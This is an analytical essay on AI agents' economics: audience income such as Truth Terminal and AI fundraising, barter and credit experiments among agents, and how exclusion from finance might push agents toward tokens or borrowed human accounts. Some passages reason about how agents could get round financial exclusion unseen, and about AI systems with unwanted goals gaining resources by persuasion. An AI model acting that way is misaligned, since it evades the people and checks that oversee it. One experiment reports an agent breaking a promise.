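Attention is the limited time people have for reading, watching and listening. An agent can have a lot of it without being trusted, because an audience only has to find the agent interesting. Reputation is what others believe about how an agent will behave. An agent that checks invoices perfectly for three clients has an excellent reputation but almost no audience.

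Attention works poorly as money by most measures. An agent can't save the ten minutes that someone spent on its posts yesterday. It can accumulate followers, but a follower has only agreed to be shown future posts and may ignore them all. It can't pay with followers either. If it recommends a data seller to 10,000 people, the seller gets some publicity but can't use that publicity to pay its own suppliers. Follower counts are also easy to inflate with fake accounts, and a platform can suspend the agent's own account.

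People may send gifts to an agent with an audience, advertisers may pay it for mentions, and fans may launch a crypto token and give it some. The agent ends up with dollars or crypto each time, so attention is a way of earning money, not a replacement for it. Followers may also do things on request, such as opening an account for the agent, which comes closest to replacing money.

For gifts, the arithmetic is simple:

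income = people reached × share who give × average gift

Suppose an agent's account reaches 60,000 people and one in a thousand gives $20. It receives $1,200, enough to rent an H100 chip for about 18 days at October 2026 prices. The agent has to ask again the next month, when the same 60 people may have lost interest.

### Truth Terminal

The best-known agent with an audience is Truth Terminal, an account on X. Andy Ayrey, an artist and web designer in rural New Zealand, released it in the spring of 2024. Lazar (2024), in *The Rise and Fall (and Rise Again) of the First AI Agent*, says Ayrey made the bot by further training Meta's open model Llama on his own conversations with Anthropic's Claude Opus. It posted crude jokes and promoted a mock religion based on an obscene internet picture. Ayrey let it write what it liked, but he filtered out racism and chose which posts it replied to. In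 CIP's interview *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, he describes choosing between branches of the model's output.

The bot had only a few dozen followers until the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen followed it that summer, according to the journalist Burt Helm. On 9 July he sent $50,000 of bitcoin to a wallet address the account had posted, according to Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin* (2024). *Truth Terminal* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2024) describes the money as a grant to the bot. By October the account had 63,400 followers, the Daily Dot reported.

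That month an anonymous developer created GOAT, a memecoin (a crypto token based on a joke) named after the mock religion. An X user invited the bot to post a wallet address where people could send it some, and the account replied with one. The bot came to hold about 1.93 million GOAT, which was worth $1 million when the price reached 52 cents on 20 October. Within days the price peaked at 85 cents, and all the GOAT in existence was worth almost $900 million. The bot had made the token famous but held only about 0.2% of it. Ayrey reported holding another 1.25 million GOAT himself. Andreessen denied owning any, according to the crypto data firm Arkham (2024).

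The bot neither owned nor controlled these assets. Many people tried to trick it into sending them its tokens, but Lazar points out that this was futile because the bot could act only through Ayrey. The assets were probably also legally his. *Advancing Open Source AI Through Benchmarks and Bold Experimentation*, from Andreessen's firm a16z, lists Ayrey as a grant recipient, with the bot's account in brackets after his name. The list may concern a different grant, but it suggests that the firm thought of the recipient as a person.

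In January 2025 Ayrey announced that he had set up a foundation to hold the bot's wallets and intellectual property, with a council of people to act for it. The crypto news site CoinGape reports that he meant this to preserve the bot's "sovereignty". But only Ayrey and the council can sign anything, so the foundation moved control from one person to several.

The foundation also sold part of the bot's holding of another memecoin, Fartcoin, to an anonymous buyer on 21 January, according to ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal established a foundation and completed off-exchange trading of FARTCOIN*. It made the sale privately, on condition that the buyer would not resell in a way that moved the market price. The foundation spent part of the proceeds on more GOAT, which it planned to keep for the long term. Ayrey said the foundation could now afford to hire staff, make grants and buy equipment such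 as GPUs.

This is the best evidence that an audience can fund an AI system's running costs, since the tokens had value only because the bot and its jokes attracted attention. But the income was unstable. CoinGape reports that a large trader swapped $1.2 million of Fartcoin for 3.07 million GOAT at around the same time, which implies a price of about 39 cents. The bot's original 1.93 million GOAT would then have been worth about $750,000, less than half their value at the October peak. Reliable figures for 2026 are hard to find. If the foundation kept to its plan, its spending power still depends on demand for a memecoin from 2024.

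### An experiment with real donations

Nobody can rerun 2024 without the bot's posts to find out how much they contributed. For donations, an experiment has measured the effect of an AI's words directly. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, gave 2,888 people in an online study a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to the charity Save the Children. Before deciding, each person had a text conversation, typically about ten minutes long. The software assigned them at random to one of three partners:

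- Claude Opus 4.6, which had instructions to give concrete facts about what donations achieve
- one of 18 professional canvassers, from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the same charity
- an AI that talked about a neutral topic, as a control

People who talked to Claude gave 21.3 pence more on average than the control group, while those who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more. The 14.7 pence gap has a 95% confidence interval of 11.3 to 18.1, so it is very unlikely to be chance. More people donated after talking to Claude, and those who donated gave more.

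The canvassers had good reason to try hard, since they earned £140 an hour and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. But they had to type, which is probably not how most of them usually work. Participants also did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI, so an agent that says it is an AI when it asks for money might do better or worse.

The researchers also had to pay for attention. Participants earned about £12 an hour, so a ten-minute conversation cost about £2 and brought in about 21 pence of extra donations. Each participant could give at most £1, so no persuader could have covered that cost. Real donors often give far more, but outside a study an agent has to find people who will talk to it for ten minutes without being paid, and the experiment did not test whether it can.

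Long messages may make this harder. In related tests on political opinions, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI wrote 294 words per reply, compared with 54 for champion debaters. When they limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters with extra coaching. If the same is true of donations, an agent's advantage depends on an audience willing to read a lot, as paid participants are.

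When the researchers offered the same people another £1 about four and a half months later, they detected no remaining effect on giving from either Claude or the canvassers. An agent that had to pay for a server every month would need to keep persuading people.

### Fundraising in the AI Village

The AI Village, run by the organisation AI Digest, is closer to real fundraising because its agents had to find their own donors. Each agent has a computer and access to a group chat, and the public can watch. Tekofsky's *Season 1 Recap* describes the first run in 2025, when four agents worked for about two hours a day over 30 days to raise money for charity. The most effective agent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, set up a donation page, posted on Twitter and sent out a press release. The agents' appeal, *Last Chance to Make a Difference!*, gives their target as $7,000.

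In 2026 newer and more capable agents tried again for a similar number of hours, this time for Doctors Without Borders.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount raised | $1,984 | $510 |
| Supporters | 26 | 17 |
| Average per supporter | $76 | $30 |
| Could viewers talk to the agents in the group chat? | Yes | No |

*More capable AI, less money raised* (Tekofsky, 2026) attributes the fall mainly to a loss of human interest. Viewers had been the main donors in 2025, when they could chat with the agents, help them and distract them with requests for games. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet made up an email address while trying to thank donors, for instance, a person had to tell it the address wasn't real. By 2026 people were also used to AI agents, so an agent-run fundraiser was less of a novelty.

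The 2026 agents also had some outside help. AI Digest's *#rest Collaboration Showcase* describes a supporter called Minuteandone who told GPT-5.4 that it could open a YouTube channel, reported broken links and suggested making a game. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote this summary, which warns that it may contain errors. For weeks the agents also wrongly believed that the previous year's total was only $232. They had raised $300 by the time a staff member corrected them, so they may have tried less hard than they would have with the right target.

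The agents aimed most of their promotion at other AIs, which shows that publicity is worth little without human attention. On ClawPrint, a small blogging platform for agents, Claude Opus wrote 187,270 of the 187,460 comments. It could write almost unlimited comments, but the number of people with money to donate stayed the same.

All of this money went to established charities rather than to the agents, and some donors presumably cared more about malaria or vitamin A than about who was asking. People may be less generous when the cause is an agent's own running costs. *AI Has Learned to Panhandle* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that the news site Futurism received more than a dozen emails in six weeks from agents on a platform called iLands, most of them offering articles or other services for money. One agent, Yun, wrote that it had been trying for two weeks to earn its first $20 and that its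 service had received no orders in 26 days. It also wrote that every action used up its token budget, and its profile picture appeared to show a child. Futurism did write about the emails, but the article described how unpleasant they were. These emails to one newsroom are weak evidence of how such agents do in general, but they help balance the story of the AI millionaire.

### Who did the earning?

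Sceptics can argue that in all these cases people earned the money and the agent was only the subject. A panda can bring a zoo a great deal of money, but nobody thinks the panda earned it or could spend it.

Truth Terminal fits this description well. Andreessen made the account prominent, a stranger created the GOAT token, traders promoted it, and Ayrey chose the replies and held the keys. Lazar also recounts that GOAT's price plunged when someone took a spelling mistake as proof that a human was writing the posts. So buyers were paying partly for the idea that the author was an AI. That idea required a model, but almost any sufficiently odd one might have worked.

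Ayrey partly disagrees. He told CIP that the model's humour had persuaded him to act on its behalf. He has an obvious interest in the story, but the claim is plausible, and the donation experiment is much stronger evidence that an AI's words can cause people to give. The sceptical argument is more convincing about the audience than about the persuasion, because people supplied the audience in all three cases. A famous investor brought Truth Terminal its followers, researchers paid for Claude's listeners, and AI Digest had built the Village's viewership around a public experiment.

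A better test would change what the agent does while keeping its publicity the same. An operator could choose at random, each week, whether the agent writes its own appeals or a person writes them under the agent's name. If income stayed the same, people would be paying because the appeals carry the agent's name, whoever wrote them. It would also help to record every post that a human selected, edited or blocked. Another useful test would be to start a hundred agents with no followers or sponsor and report the income of all of them, because only the rare success makes the news.

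An agent may receive money from an audience without being able to spend it. Even if Truth Terminal's posts had earned every cent, the bot would still have needed Ayrey's agreement to buy a GPU. To test this, an operator would have to give an agent its own key, stop paying its bills and see whether it could keep itself running on what its audience sent.

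## Barter and mutual credit between AI agents

Agents can also trade data, code and processor time directly with one another, without an audience or dollars. Researchers have been putting artificial agents into markets without money since 1990. The earliest agents were simple programs that had to discover trade by trial and error, while recent ones are language models trained on a lot of text about money.

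### Programs that learned to accept salt

Marimon, McGrattan and Sargent (1990), in *Money as a Medium of Exchange in an Economy*, put learning programs into the Kiyotaki–Wright model of millers, fishers and salt-makers, with 50 programs of each type. The programs had to consume a good to learn whether it gave them utility, and store it to learn its storage cost.

Each program had a list of scored rules, such as "if you hold flour and your partner offers fish, refuse". It followed the highest-scoring rule that fitted the situation, then adjusted that rule's score according to the result. Rules for eating passed part of their reward back to rules for trading, so a program could learn to accept a good that brought a reward only later.

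Salt, the cheapest good to store, became money. After 1,000 rounds, 51% of the fishers were holding salt they didn't want to eat, close to the 50% the theory predicts. Programs that started with random rules and had to invent better ones took longer to adopt salt as money.

The programs did worse when the theory called for trading through an awkward good. Marimon and colleagues made eating five times as rewarding, so that a patient miller should accept fish and pass it on to a salt-maker. The millers accepted fish but then ate it, although this earned them no reward, because their rules for eating were too crude to distinguish fish from salt. The learning method was probably at fault, since a different method that Marimon tried with another colleague reached the predicted pattern in 25 of 30 runs.

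In another version, 48 of the 150 programs started with a token that nobody could eat and had no storage cost. The token soon circulated as money. But when salt also had almost no storage cost, the market didn't stabilise, probably because salt was too good a substitute for the token. A later simulation, *Origin of Money*, found that when several goods have identical properties, the agents' starting beliefs determine which one becomes money, and that small random changes in behaviour can make that money collapse.

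### Apples and bananas

In *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Johanson, Hughes and colleagues at DeepMind trained agents that moved around a map, picked fruit and learned everything from rewards. Half were good at picking apples but preferred bananas, and the other half were the reverse. Agents could make offers such as "give 1 apple for 2 bananas", and the software swapped the fruit if a nearby agent made a matching offer.

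The agents learned to trade, and their prices mostly responded to supply. In one setting, making one kind of tree more common moved the price from one-for-one to about three of the plentiful fruit for two of the other. On a map with an apple-rich region at one end and a banana-rich region at the other, each fruit was cheaper where it was plentiful. Some agents became merchants, buying fruit in one region and selling it in another.

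No common currency appeared in the experiment. It couldn't have produced a useful one, because with only two goods, money would not have reduced the number of meetings agents needed to trade. Johanson and colleagues left to future work the question of whether one good would become a currency in a larger market.

The agents also depended heavily on the software that swapped the fruit. When they could only drop an item or give it away, they never learned to trade, because an agent that gave away an apple got nothing back from partners that hadn't learned to trade either. Increasing the penalty for moving also nearly stopped trade, unless the researchers added a marketplace that always bought and sold. Radford's prisoners had similarly relied on their notice boards.

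AI agents built on language models wouldn't have to discover barter, because their training data describes it. Two agents making a trade would still have to decide which of them delivers first. A blockchain contract can swap two crypto tokens simultaneously, but it can't do the same with an hour of processor time and a careful code review.

### Six agents short of energy

In *AI Agent Economics*, Zhang and Shang (2026) tested whether agents based on language models would start trading without being told to. They ran 24 main worlds, some with GPT models and others with DeepSeek models. Each world had six identical agents and lasted up to 25 days.

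An agent started with 38 units of energy. It used 3 units a day to stay in the world and 0.08 for each call to its language model, and it dropped out permanently when it ran out. It could earn more by solving cybersecurity puzzles. There were three a day, worth 14, 22 and 34 units, and a program checked the answers, so an agent couldn't earn energy by pretending to have solved one. Agents could send messages, elect a leader and give energy to one another. Their instructions didn't tell them to cooperate, trade or keep promises.

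The main comparison used twelve of the worlds, and their agents were very poor. Each agent made about 23 model calls a day, which cost nearly 5 units, so its starting balance lasted about eight days. Together the agents solved only 62 puzzles, nearly all of the easiest kind. The average world earned about 79 units in total, although 70 were available every day.

Even so, the agents made 86 transfers, totaling about 135 units. Of these, 34 went to agents that couldn't afford the next daily charge, and 30 of the recipients survived it. Zhang and Shang also counted 18 loans, including only cases with messages about a debt and a repayment within a day. Two of the 12 worlds had no transfers.

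In half of these worlds the elected leader decided who got the puzzles. In the other half the leader had only a title, and the software assigned puzzles at random. Candidates promised puzzles to other agents only where the leader could deliver them. One agent offered another a puzzle in return for its support, won the election and gave all three puzzles to others. It later admitted breaking the promise. Leaders with real power made the worlds more unequal, but they also reduced the number of days when nobody was assigned work.

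Zhang and Shang ran a separate world without puzzles, in which the elected leader chose how much energy a public supply provided. The six agents sent 83 messages but made no transfers. Zhang and Shang conclude that being able to send energy isn't enough to produce trade without productive work. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin because it comes from a single world, and two of the 12 worlds with work had no transfers either. All six agents also dropped out with energy left because they had used up a separate quota of model calls, so they may have made no transfers because they weren't short of energy.

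### When energy stopped mattering

Zhang and Shang used the remaining 12 worlds to change one condition at a time. Removing the instruction to survive made little difference to how often agents rescued one another. Replacing political words such as "leader" with neutral symbols didn't stop them from competing for the job.

Making energy useless had a much larger effect. In four worlds, agents could still see their balances and send energy to each other, but running out had no consequences. Agents made one transfer in these worlds, compared with 41 in four matched worlds where energy mattered. They still bargained over who got the puzzles, making 36 promises of work, keeping nine, and completing five exchanges of a vote for a puzzle.

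In these totals, the two GPT worlds account for 39 of the 40 lost transfers, and the two DeepSeek worlds account for the whole increase in promises. Each change therefore comes from only two worlds and one family of models, so other agents may well produce different numbers.

The worlds with useless energy are the closest thing here to a test of whether agents adopt a token as money. Energy could have worked like a banknote, since every agent held some and could send it to anyone. Agents wanted votes and puzzles, but they swapped one for the other directly and hardly ever paid with energy. Monetary theory allows this outcome, since nobody has a reason to accept a token if nobody else does. Yet agents competed for puzzles that paid only in energy, perhaps because language models are trained to complete tasks.

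Worlds this small can show that agents are able to lend, rescue and bargain without instructions, but not whether a currency would emerge from barter. Energy was the only good that agents could send each other, and where it mattered, it already resembled cigarettes in a prison camp, because agents both used it up and passed it on. Six agents can also easily remember who did what for whom, so they need money less than thousands of strangers would. A better test would have at least three useful goods, many more agents and no obvious currency.

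### A town that didn't spend

Agents that have money may not use it well. *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, 2026) describes a simulation of a tourist district in Pokhara, Nepal, with 100 agents and 762 businesses and other places. Agents worked shifts, bought food and had bank balances. Some owned businesses and could set prices and wages. The software accounted for every rupee. Most of the 91 runs the researchers analysed covered two simulated weeks, and the longest covered 26.

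To find out how money moved through the town, the study compared runs with few tourists to runs with 12 times as many. Business revenue was 4.6 times as high with more tourists. About 50% more businesses made a sale, and each of those took in about three times as much. But the extra money stayed with the businesses. Total wages rose by only 3%, which could easily be chance, and owners changed the price of only about 0.3% of the items on their menus.

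Agents hardly spent money given directly to them either. Regmi and colleagues gave 5,000 rupees each to 20 agents chosen at random. Nearly two weeks later, those agents still had 96.7% of the extra money. Human households typically spend 20% to 50% of a windfall.

Their explanation is that nothing in the simulation passed higher revenue on to workers automatically, and the owners rarely chose to do it. In a typical run, agents used the price-change command in about 18 of roughly 28,000 actions. The fixed starting menus also made prices sticky by design. Reminding owners that they could raise wages might have changed the result, but the researchers didn't test this.

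Other features of the simulation may have mattered too. About 97% of invitations to talk failed, mainly because the platform limited how many conversations an agent could have, so agents would have found it hard to negotiate. Most runs used a fairly small open model, Qwen3.8-27B, and a stronger model might well have spent more. When Regmi and colleagues replaced Qwen with gpt-oss-20b, every outcome they compared changed, whereas removing the agents' memory had no detectable effect on the economy.

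### The babysitting club

Saving can do even more damage when a group issues its own money, as happened at the Capitol Hill Baby Sitting Co-op in Washington. Sweeney and Sweeney (1977) first described the case to economists in *Monetary Theory and the Great Capitol Hill Baby Sitting Co-op Crisis*, and Paul Krugman made it famous in his books and in Slate.

The club's members looked after each other's children and paid with coupons, or scrip, each worth half an hour of babysitting. According to econlife's *the monetary policy of a babysitting cooperative* (2014), about 150 families each received 40 coupons, enough for 20 hours. They could earn more only by babysitting or helping run the club.

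The trouble started when many couples wanted to save coupons for future evenings out, so they stayed at home and offered to babysit. But one couple could earn coupons only if another went out. Hardly anyone could earn any, and people became even more reluctant to spend. The club had plenty of willing sitters and parents who would have liked an evening out, but too few coupons.

The club's own budget had helped cause the shortage. Marginal Revolution's *The baby sitting co-op story, examined in light of the original source* (2011) reports that Matthew Klein blamed "contractionary fiscal policy". Figures from econlife suggest how this could happen. Each family paid 14 hours a year in dues, while the members who matched sitters with parents earned one hour a month for each family in their group, or 12 hours a year. If the club had no other spending, it took two hours per family out of circulation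 every year, a tenth of the original supply.

A rule requiring members to go out more often didn't work, but couples began to go out again when the club issued more coupons. The club then issued too many. Most couples felt rich and no longer wanted to spend their evenings babysitting, so parents couldn't find sitters.

The club's constitution fixed the price of babysitting at one coupon per half-hour, so the excess coupons caused a shortage of sitters instead of raising the price as they would have in an ordinary market. In a passage reproduced in kitchen table math's *boom and bust* (2011), the Sweeneys complain that few members recognised a monetary problem and most thought that others weren't doing their share.

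### Too few coupons and too many

In *Optimizing Scrip Systems* (2012), Kash, Friedman and Halpern worked out how much scrip such a group needs. They meant their model for networks of computers that share files or processing, so it suits AI agents well.

In each round, one randomly chosen agent wants a job done and needs one coupon to pay for it. The agents that are able and willing volunteer, and one of them gets the job and the coupon. The buyer gains more from the job than the worker loses by doing it, so every completed job benefits the group as a whole.

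An agent works now so that it can buy something later. Suppose an agent loses 0.5 units of utility by doing a job and gains 1 by having one done for it, and values a benefit 1% less for each day it has to wait. If it would otherwise run out of coupons in 30 days, an extra coupon is worth about 0.74 to it today, so it should work. If it wouldn't run out for 100 days, the coupon is worth only 0.37, so it should rest. Kash and colleagues show that agents do nearly as well as possible by volunteering only when they have fewer than some number of coupons, k.

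If the agents are all alike and there are many of them, the share that holds i coupons settles close to

λ^i / (1 + λ + λ² + … + λ^k)

where λ is whatever number gives the right average. If agents stop working at four coupons and the average is two, λ is 1 and all five possible balances, from zero to four, are equally common. The table gives the results for other averages, with k kept at four.

| Average coupons per agent | Agents with none, who can't buy | Agents with four, who won't work |
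|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46% | 5% |
| 2 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 5% | 46% |
| 4 | 0% | 100% |

When agents hold an average of one coupon each, almost half of all requests fail because the buyer can't pay. Adding coupons helps, and a large group still has plenty of agents willing to work when the average is three. When the average reaches four, no agent will do the job, even though every buyer can pay.

In practice the collapse comes sooner, because agents don't keep k at four. When coupons are plentiful, an agent takes longer to run out, so it stops working at a lower balance. If the average is three coupons and every agent lowers k to three, they all have exactly three and nobody works. A coupon then buys nothing, so agents have no reason to earn one. Kash and colleagues call this a monetary crash. The group does best just below the point where the crash happens, so aiming for the best result is risky.

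Agents that work for free have the same effect as extra coupons. In one of the paper's examples, each agent can do 1% of the jobs, and about 1,145 unpaid helpers are enough to make everyone else stop working, however large the network is. Hoarders have the opposite effect because they take coupons out of circulation. This makes it harder for others to buy, but hoarders also make a crash less likely because they never stop wanting to earn. A group of agents that saved as much as those in the simulated town would need many more coupons than one that spent freely.

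The crash depends on fixed prices. Raising the price of a job from one coupon to two has the same effect as halving everyone's coupons, so a group can correct an excess of coupons by raising the price. Letting agents set prices freely would do this automatically, but Kash and colleagues warn that it can lead to speculation and effort spent on haggling. Software can haggle with little effort, though the business owners in Regmi's town hardly ever changed a price, even when demand soared.

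### Data, code and compute

A group of agents could use mutual credit rather than coupons, as the Argentine barter clubs did before they printed notes. Members' balances on a shared ledger can fall below zero, and together they always add up to zero. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) suggests community currencies as a model for groups of AI agents, partly to share computing more fairly, but cautions that they may behave differently at a larger scale.

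Suppose three agents each have one thing to sell. The data agent has a cleaned dataset and needs 10 hours on a GPU. The coding agent has a script and needs the dataset. The compute agent has GPU time and needs the script. They agree that a GPU-hour is worth 1 credit, the script 6 and the dataset 10.

No two of them can barter and both get what they need. The coding agent could swap its script for 6 GPU-hours that it doesn't need and offer those to the data agent. Compute would then serve as commodity money, as salt did for the fishers. But the hours would have to be transferable and still available when the data agent needed them, and 6 hours wouldn't be enough to buy a dataset worth 10. A three-way swap, like the ones Russian factories arranged in the 1990s, would also fail because of this difference in value, unless somebody accepted a bad price.

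On a ledger they can trade one step at a time.

| | Data agent | Coding agent | Compute agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Compute agent buys the script for 6 | 0 | +6 | −6 |
| Coding agent buys the dataset for 10 | +10 | −4 | −6 |
| Data agent buys 10 GPU-hours for 10 | 0 | −4 | +4 |

Each agent has what it needed. The coding agent still owes the group 4 credits, so it can pay them off by selling something to either of the others.

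The agents have to decide how far below zero a balance may go. A limit of 6 credits is just enough for the trades in the table. If the coding agent had tried to buy the dataset first, its balance would have had to fall to −10, so the purchase would have been rejected. A limit of 6 works much like giving each member six coupons at the start, so the results on scrip apply here too. A limit that is too low blocks useful trades, while one that is too high lets members keep buying for a long time before they have to work.

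A high limit also makes it more tempting to leave without paying. If the coding agent shuts down at the end, the other two balances add up to +4, and no trade between the remaining agents can recover those 4 credits. An agent that can easily create new identities could do this repeatedly. Kash and colleagues recommend that newcomers to a scrip system start with nothing and earn their first coupon, which removes the reward for rejoining under a new name. On a ledger, this means giving newcomers no credit until they have sold something. But if all three agents were newcomers, none could make the first purchase, so at least one must be given credit from the start.

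As with records of reputation, whoever keeps the ledger could alter it or exclude a member. If the agents kept it on a blockchain instead, they would have to pay fees in the network's own token.

The compute agent also needs dollars for electricity, because the power company won't accept credits. The Argentine barter clubs similarly depended on pesos for their ingredients. If the machine costs 60 cents an hour to run and could earn $2.70 an hour from an ordinary customer, its owner gives up that $2.70 by accepting credits. But if the machine would otherwise stand idle, the owner pays only for the extra electricity, so the agents are most likely to get GPU time on credit when no paying customer wants it.

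## Does exclusion from finance push agents towards substitutes?

An agent that sells GPU time for credits still needs somebody who can pay the power company in dollars. That dependence matters for an objection to keeping AI agents out of finance, which is that exclusion only moves their dealings to places where nobody is watching. The objection rests on four premises:

1. Some agents will try to hold resources over time.
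2. Exclusion closes ordinary accounts to them.
3. Other parties will accept some substitute.
4. Those who enforce the exclusion can't close the substitute as well.

If all four premises are true of an agent, excluding it from finance moves its activity to substitutes instead of ending it. Each premise is true of some agents, but agents that meet all four may be rare.

### Agents with a reason to save

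Most agents that handle money spend it for a principal and have no use for savings. If a bank blocks a traveller's AI assistant from her account, she buys the ticket herself, as the bank wanted, and no substitute money appears.

Agents with aims of their own are more likely to save. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that advanced AI systems will probably have some goals that people don't want them to have. Pursuing almost any goal takes computing power, and humans own all the computers, so such a system would want something to trade for compute. Their argument concerns artificial general intelligence, meaning systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, so it hardly applies to a shopping assistant.

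An agent with no principal has a more ordinary reason to save, because it must pay for its server even on days when it earns nothing. Few agents need to build up wealth, and this reserve can be small. At October's price of $2.74 an hour, an H100 costs about $66 a day, so an agent that rents one and is paid weekly needs about $460 in hand. A substitute that loses 20% of its value in a year could still hold this reserve, because it would lose little in a week.

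### Accounts that stay open

The banks' limits and the state laws leave several ways into finance. Customers give agents their passwords, and anyone with a private key can hold stablecoins. AI Frontiers notes that the personhood laws also leave open whether an agent can run a company. Liebman (2026), in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, cites Linda Halsey's argument that Idaho should repeal its ban because it conflicts with the legal status of companies operated through AI. He adds that North Dakota's law, which AI Frontiers counts among the bans, only defines "person" for interpreting the state's statutes. Legislators removed the prohibition before passing the law.

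A company needs people, though, because somebody has to register it and a bank will want to know who owns and controls it. Passwords also come from people, so stablecoins are the only one of these routes open to an agent acting alone. An agent with a human willing to help isn't really excluded, and has little reason to rely on a volatile token or a group of barter partners. Exclusion works best against agents that nobody will help, and those agents will also find it hardest to get anyone to accept a substitute.

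### Trading without a court

None of the substitutes is widely accepted. AI companies forbid customers from transferring API credits, tokens such as AKT are too volatile for savings, and agents can't spend their reputations. However, an agent may need only one supplier that will trade server time for work the agent can do, such as reviewing code.

One side then has to deliver first and risk being cheated. Salib and Goldstein illustrate this with a simple game. If a buyer and a seller don't trade, each has something worth 1. If they trade honestly, each ends up with 3. But if one takes the other's goods and gives nothing back, the cheat gets 5 and the victim 0. Whatever the other does, each does better by cheating, so sensible traders don't bother to bargain. If a court makes the cheat pay compensation and costs, the cheat ends up with only 2, so both prefer to keep the bargain.

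An AI agent can't sue, so it needs another way to hold its partners to their agreements. The legal scholar Robert Ellickson argued that neighbours can settle disputes through informal norms and reputation, with little help from the law. Salib and Goldstein accept this for small communities whose members deal with one another repeatedly, but think these methods fail when trade becomes complex and involves strangers. Substitutes are therefore more plausible among a few agents and their regular suppliers than in an open market.

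### Conversion points

An agent that holds AKT, the Akash Network's token, or is owed a favour by another agent still depends on other people to turn either one into electricity, hardware or labour, even though a bank can't cancel the token and a state legislature can't cancel the favour.

| What the agent has | What it can get directly | Who must cooperate before it gets anything else |
|---|---|---|
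| API credits | Use of the issuer's models | The issuer, and a customer who will pay for the output |
| AKT or a similar token | Machine time on its network | An exchange or private buyer, or a supplier who will take the token and convert it |
| Followers | Publicity | The platform, followers who give, and often someone with an account |
| Credit on a shared ledger | Whatever other members sell | The ledger's keeper, and a member with an income in dollars |

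An agent rarely has to buy electricity, because the machine's owner does. Suppose a machine costs 60 cents an hour to run and rents for $2.70 an hour, paid in tokens. The owner needs to convert only 22% of the rent into dollars to cover the running costs. He can do this through an exchange account in his own name, so a rule that keeps agents off the exchange doesn't affect him.

Hardware is harder to get, because even a seller who accepts tokens needs a delivery address, and somebody has to plug the machine in. A freelance worker might also accept tokens, but her landlord probably won't, so she would have to convert most of what she earned into ordinary money.

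Banks that exclude agents today can't close these routes, because the people at the conversion points are ordinary customers. A government could do much more by acting against those people. *Virtual Agent Economies* mentions the possibility of making transactions with unregistered agents illegal, and a machine owner who broke such a law could lose their business and bank account. China's ministries restricted the use of Q coins largely by giving orders to Tencent. Thousands of small machine owners in different countries would be harder to control than one company, so some of the trade would probably survive at a higher cost.

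Exclusion also raises costs, which can reduce an activity without ending it. Suppose an agent earns $80 a day in tokens and its server costs $66 a day. If converting the tokens costs 5%, the agent keeps $76 and can pay the bill. If the risk of punishment pushes the charge up to 30%, it keeps $56 and has to shut down. Exclusion only moves the activity elsewhere if agents can absorb the higher cost.

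### The person with the account

The simplest conversion point is a person who receives the money and pays the agent's bills. A friend outside the Baltimore jail played this role for a prisoner, and Andy Ayrey played it for Truth Terminal.

People willing to let an agent use their bank account may not be scarce. Most adults in rich countries have an account, and Salib and Goldstein think a reasonably capable AI could gain resources by persuading people or making them promises, even without legal rights. Claude's success at raising donations gives this some support, although asking for £1 for a children's charity is much easier than asking someone to risk their bank account.

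People the agent can trust are likely to be scarcer. Suppose a man pays the agent's bills from the $500 a month it earns and keeps 10% as his fee. In any month he could take the whole $500 instead of $50. The extra $450 equals nine future fees, so unless he has a conscience, he has a financial reason to stay honest only if he expects more than nine further payments. The agent can reduce the risk by sending $125 a week. The threshold is still nine further payments, but they take nine weeks instead of nine months.

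An agent that keeps its money in a person's bank account has no legal claim to it if that person takes it. The account holder also faces risks, since the bank may close his account or hold him responsible for payments he didn't choose. As banks get better at detecting agents, people who lend their accounts this way will probably charge more.

A borrowed account is more useful than any of the substitutes to an agent that can find a person willing to lend one. Exclusion is therefore more likely to push agents towards people's accounts than towards a new kind of money. This creates a different problem for banks and the police, who would see payments in a person's name and might never learn that an agent had chosen to make them.

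### When a credit becomes regulated money

Some issuers could make their credits more useful as money by letting holders transfer them or persuading other sellers to accept them. How far issuers can go before financial regulation applies to them depends on the country.

US rules distinguish between closed-loop credit, which works only at a particular merchant or set of locations, and open-loop credit, which works at any shop that accepts it. According to FinCEN's *Final Rule* (2011), guidance from the Treasury bureau that combats money laundering, companies running a prepaid scheme covered by the rule must keep records of customers and transactions, report suspicious activity and maintain an anti-money-laundering programme.

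Closed-loop credit is exempt if no more than $2,000 is associated with one card, code or similar device on any day. The limit applies to everything the holder has had on the device that day, not just the current balance. In FinCEN's example, someone starts with $1,500, spends $1,000 and adds $600. The balance never exceeds $1,500, but the total for the day is $2,100, so the exemption no longer applies. FinCEN thought credit for software, games or megabytes of data would probably count as closed-loop. API credits seem similar, though the guidance is much older.

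Open-loop credit is exempt only up to $1,000 a day, and it loses that exemption if people can use it abroad, transfer value to one another or top it up through anyone other than a bank or similar institution. These features don't disqualify closed-loop credit. On FinCEN's account, an AI company could apparently let agents send each other small amounts of credit and remain exempt, as long as the credit bought only the company's own services. If unrelated sellers began to accept the credit under the scheme, it would start to look open-loop.

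Other rules may still apply. Anyone who sells one person more than $10,000 of prepaid credit in a day takes on duties as a seller, unless they have reasonable procedures to prevent such sales. This could affect brokers who resell access to AI models. States license issuers separately, and the definition in *Issuing prepaid access / stored value*, from the licensing system NMLS, includes "other value that substitutes for currency".

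The European Union's 2015 payments directive similarly exempts payment instruments that people can use only on the issuer's premises, within a limited network of sellers under contract to the issuer, or for a very limited range of goods and services. The issuer must notify its regulator when payments over 12 months exceed €1 million.

The European Union regulates crypto tokens under a separate law, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1114 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as MiCA. It applies to digital representations of value or rights that people can transfer and store using a distributed ledger or similar technology. That definition includes a transferable compute token on a blockchain, but not an ordinary API credit, which sits in the company's own database and which customers can't transfer.

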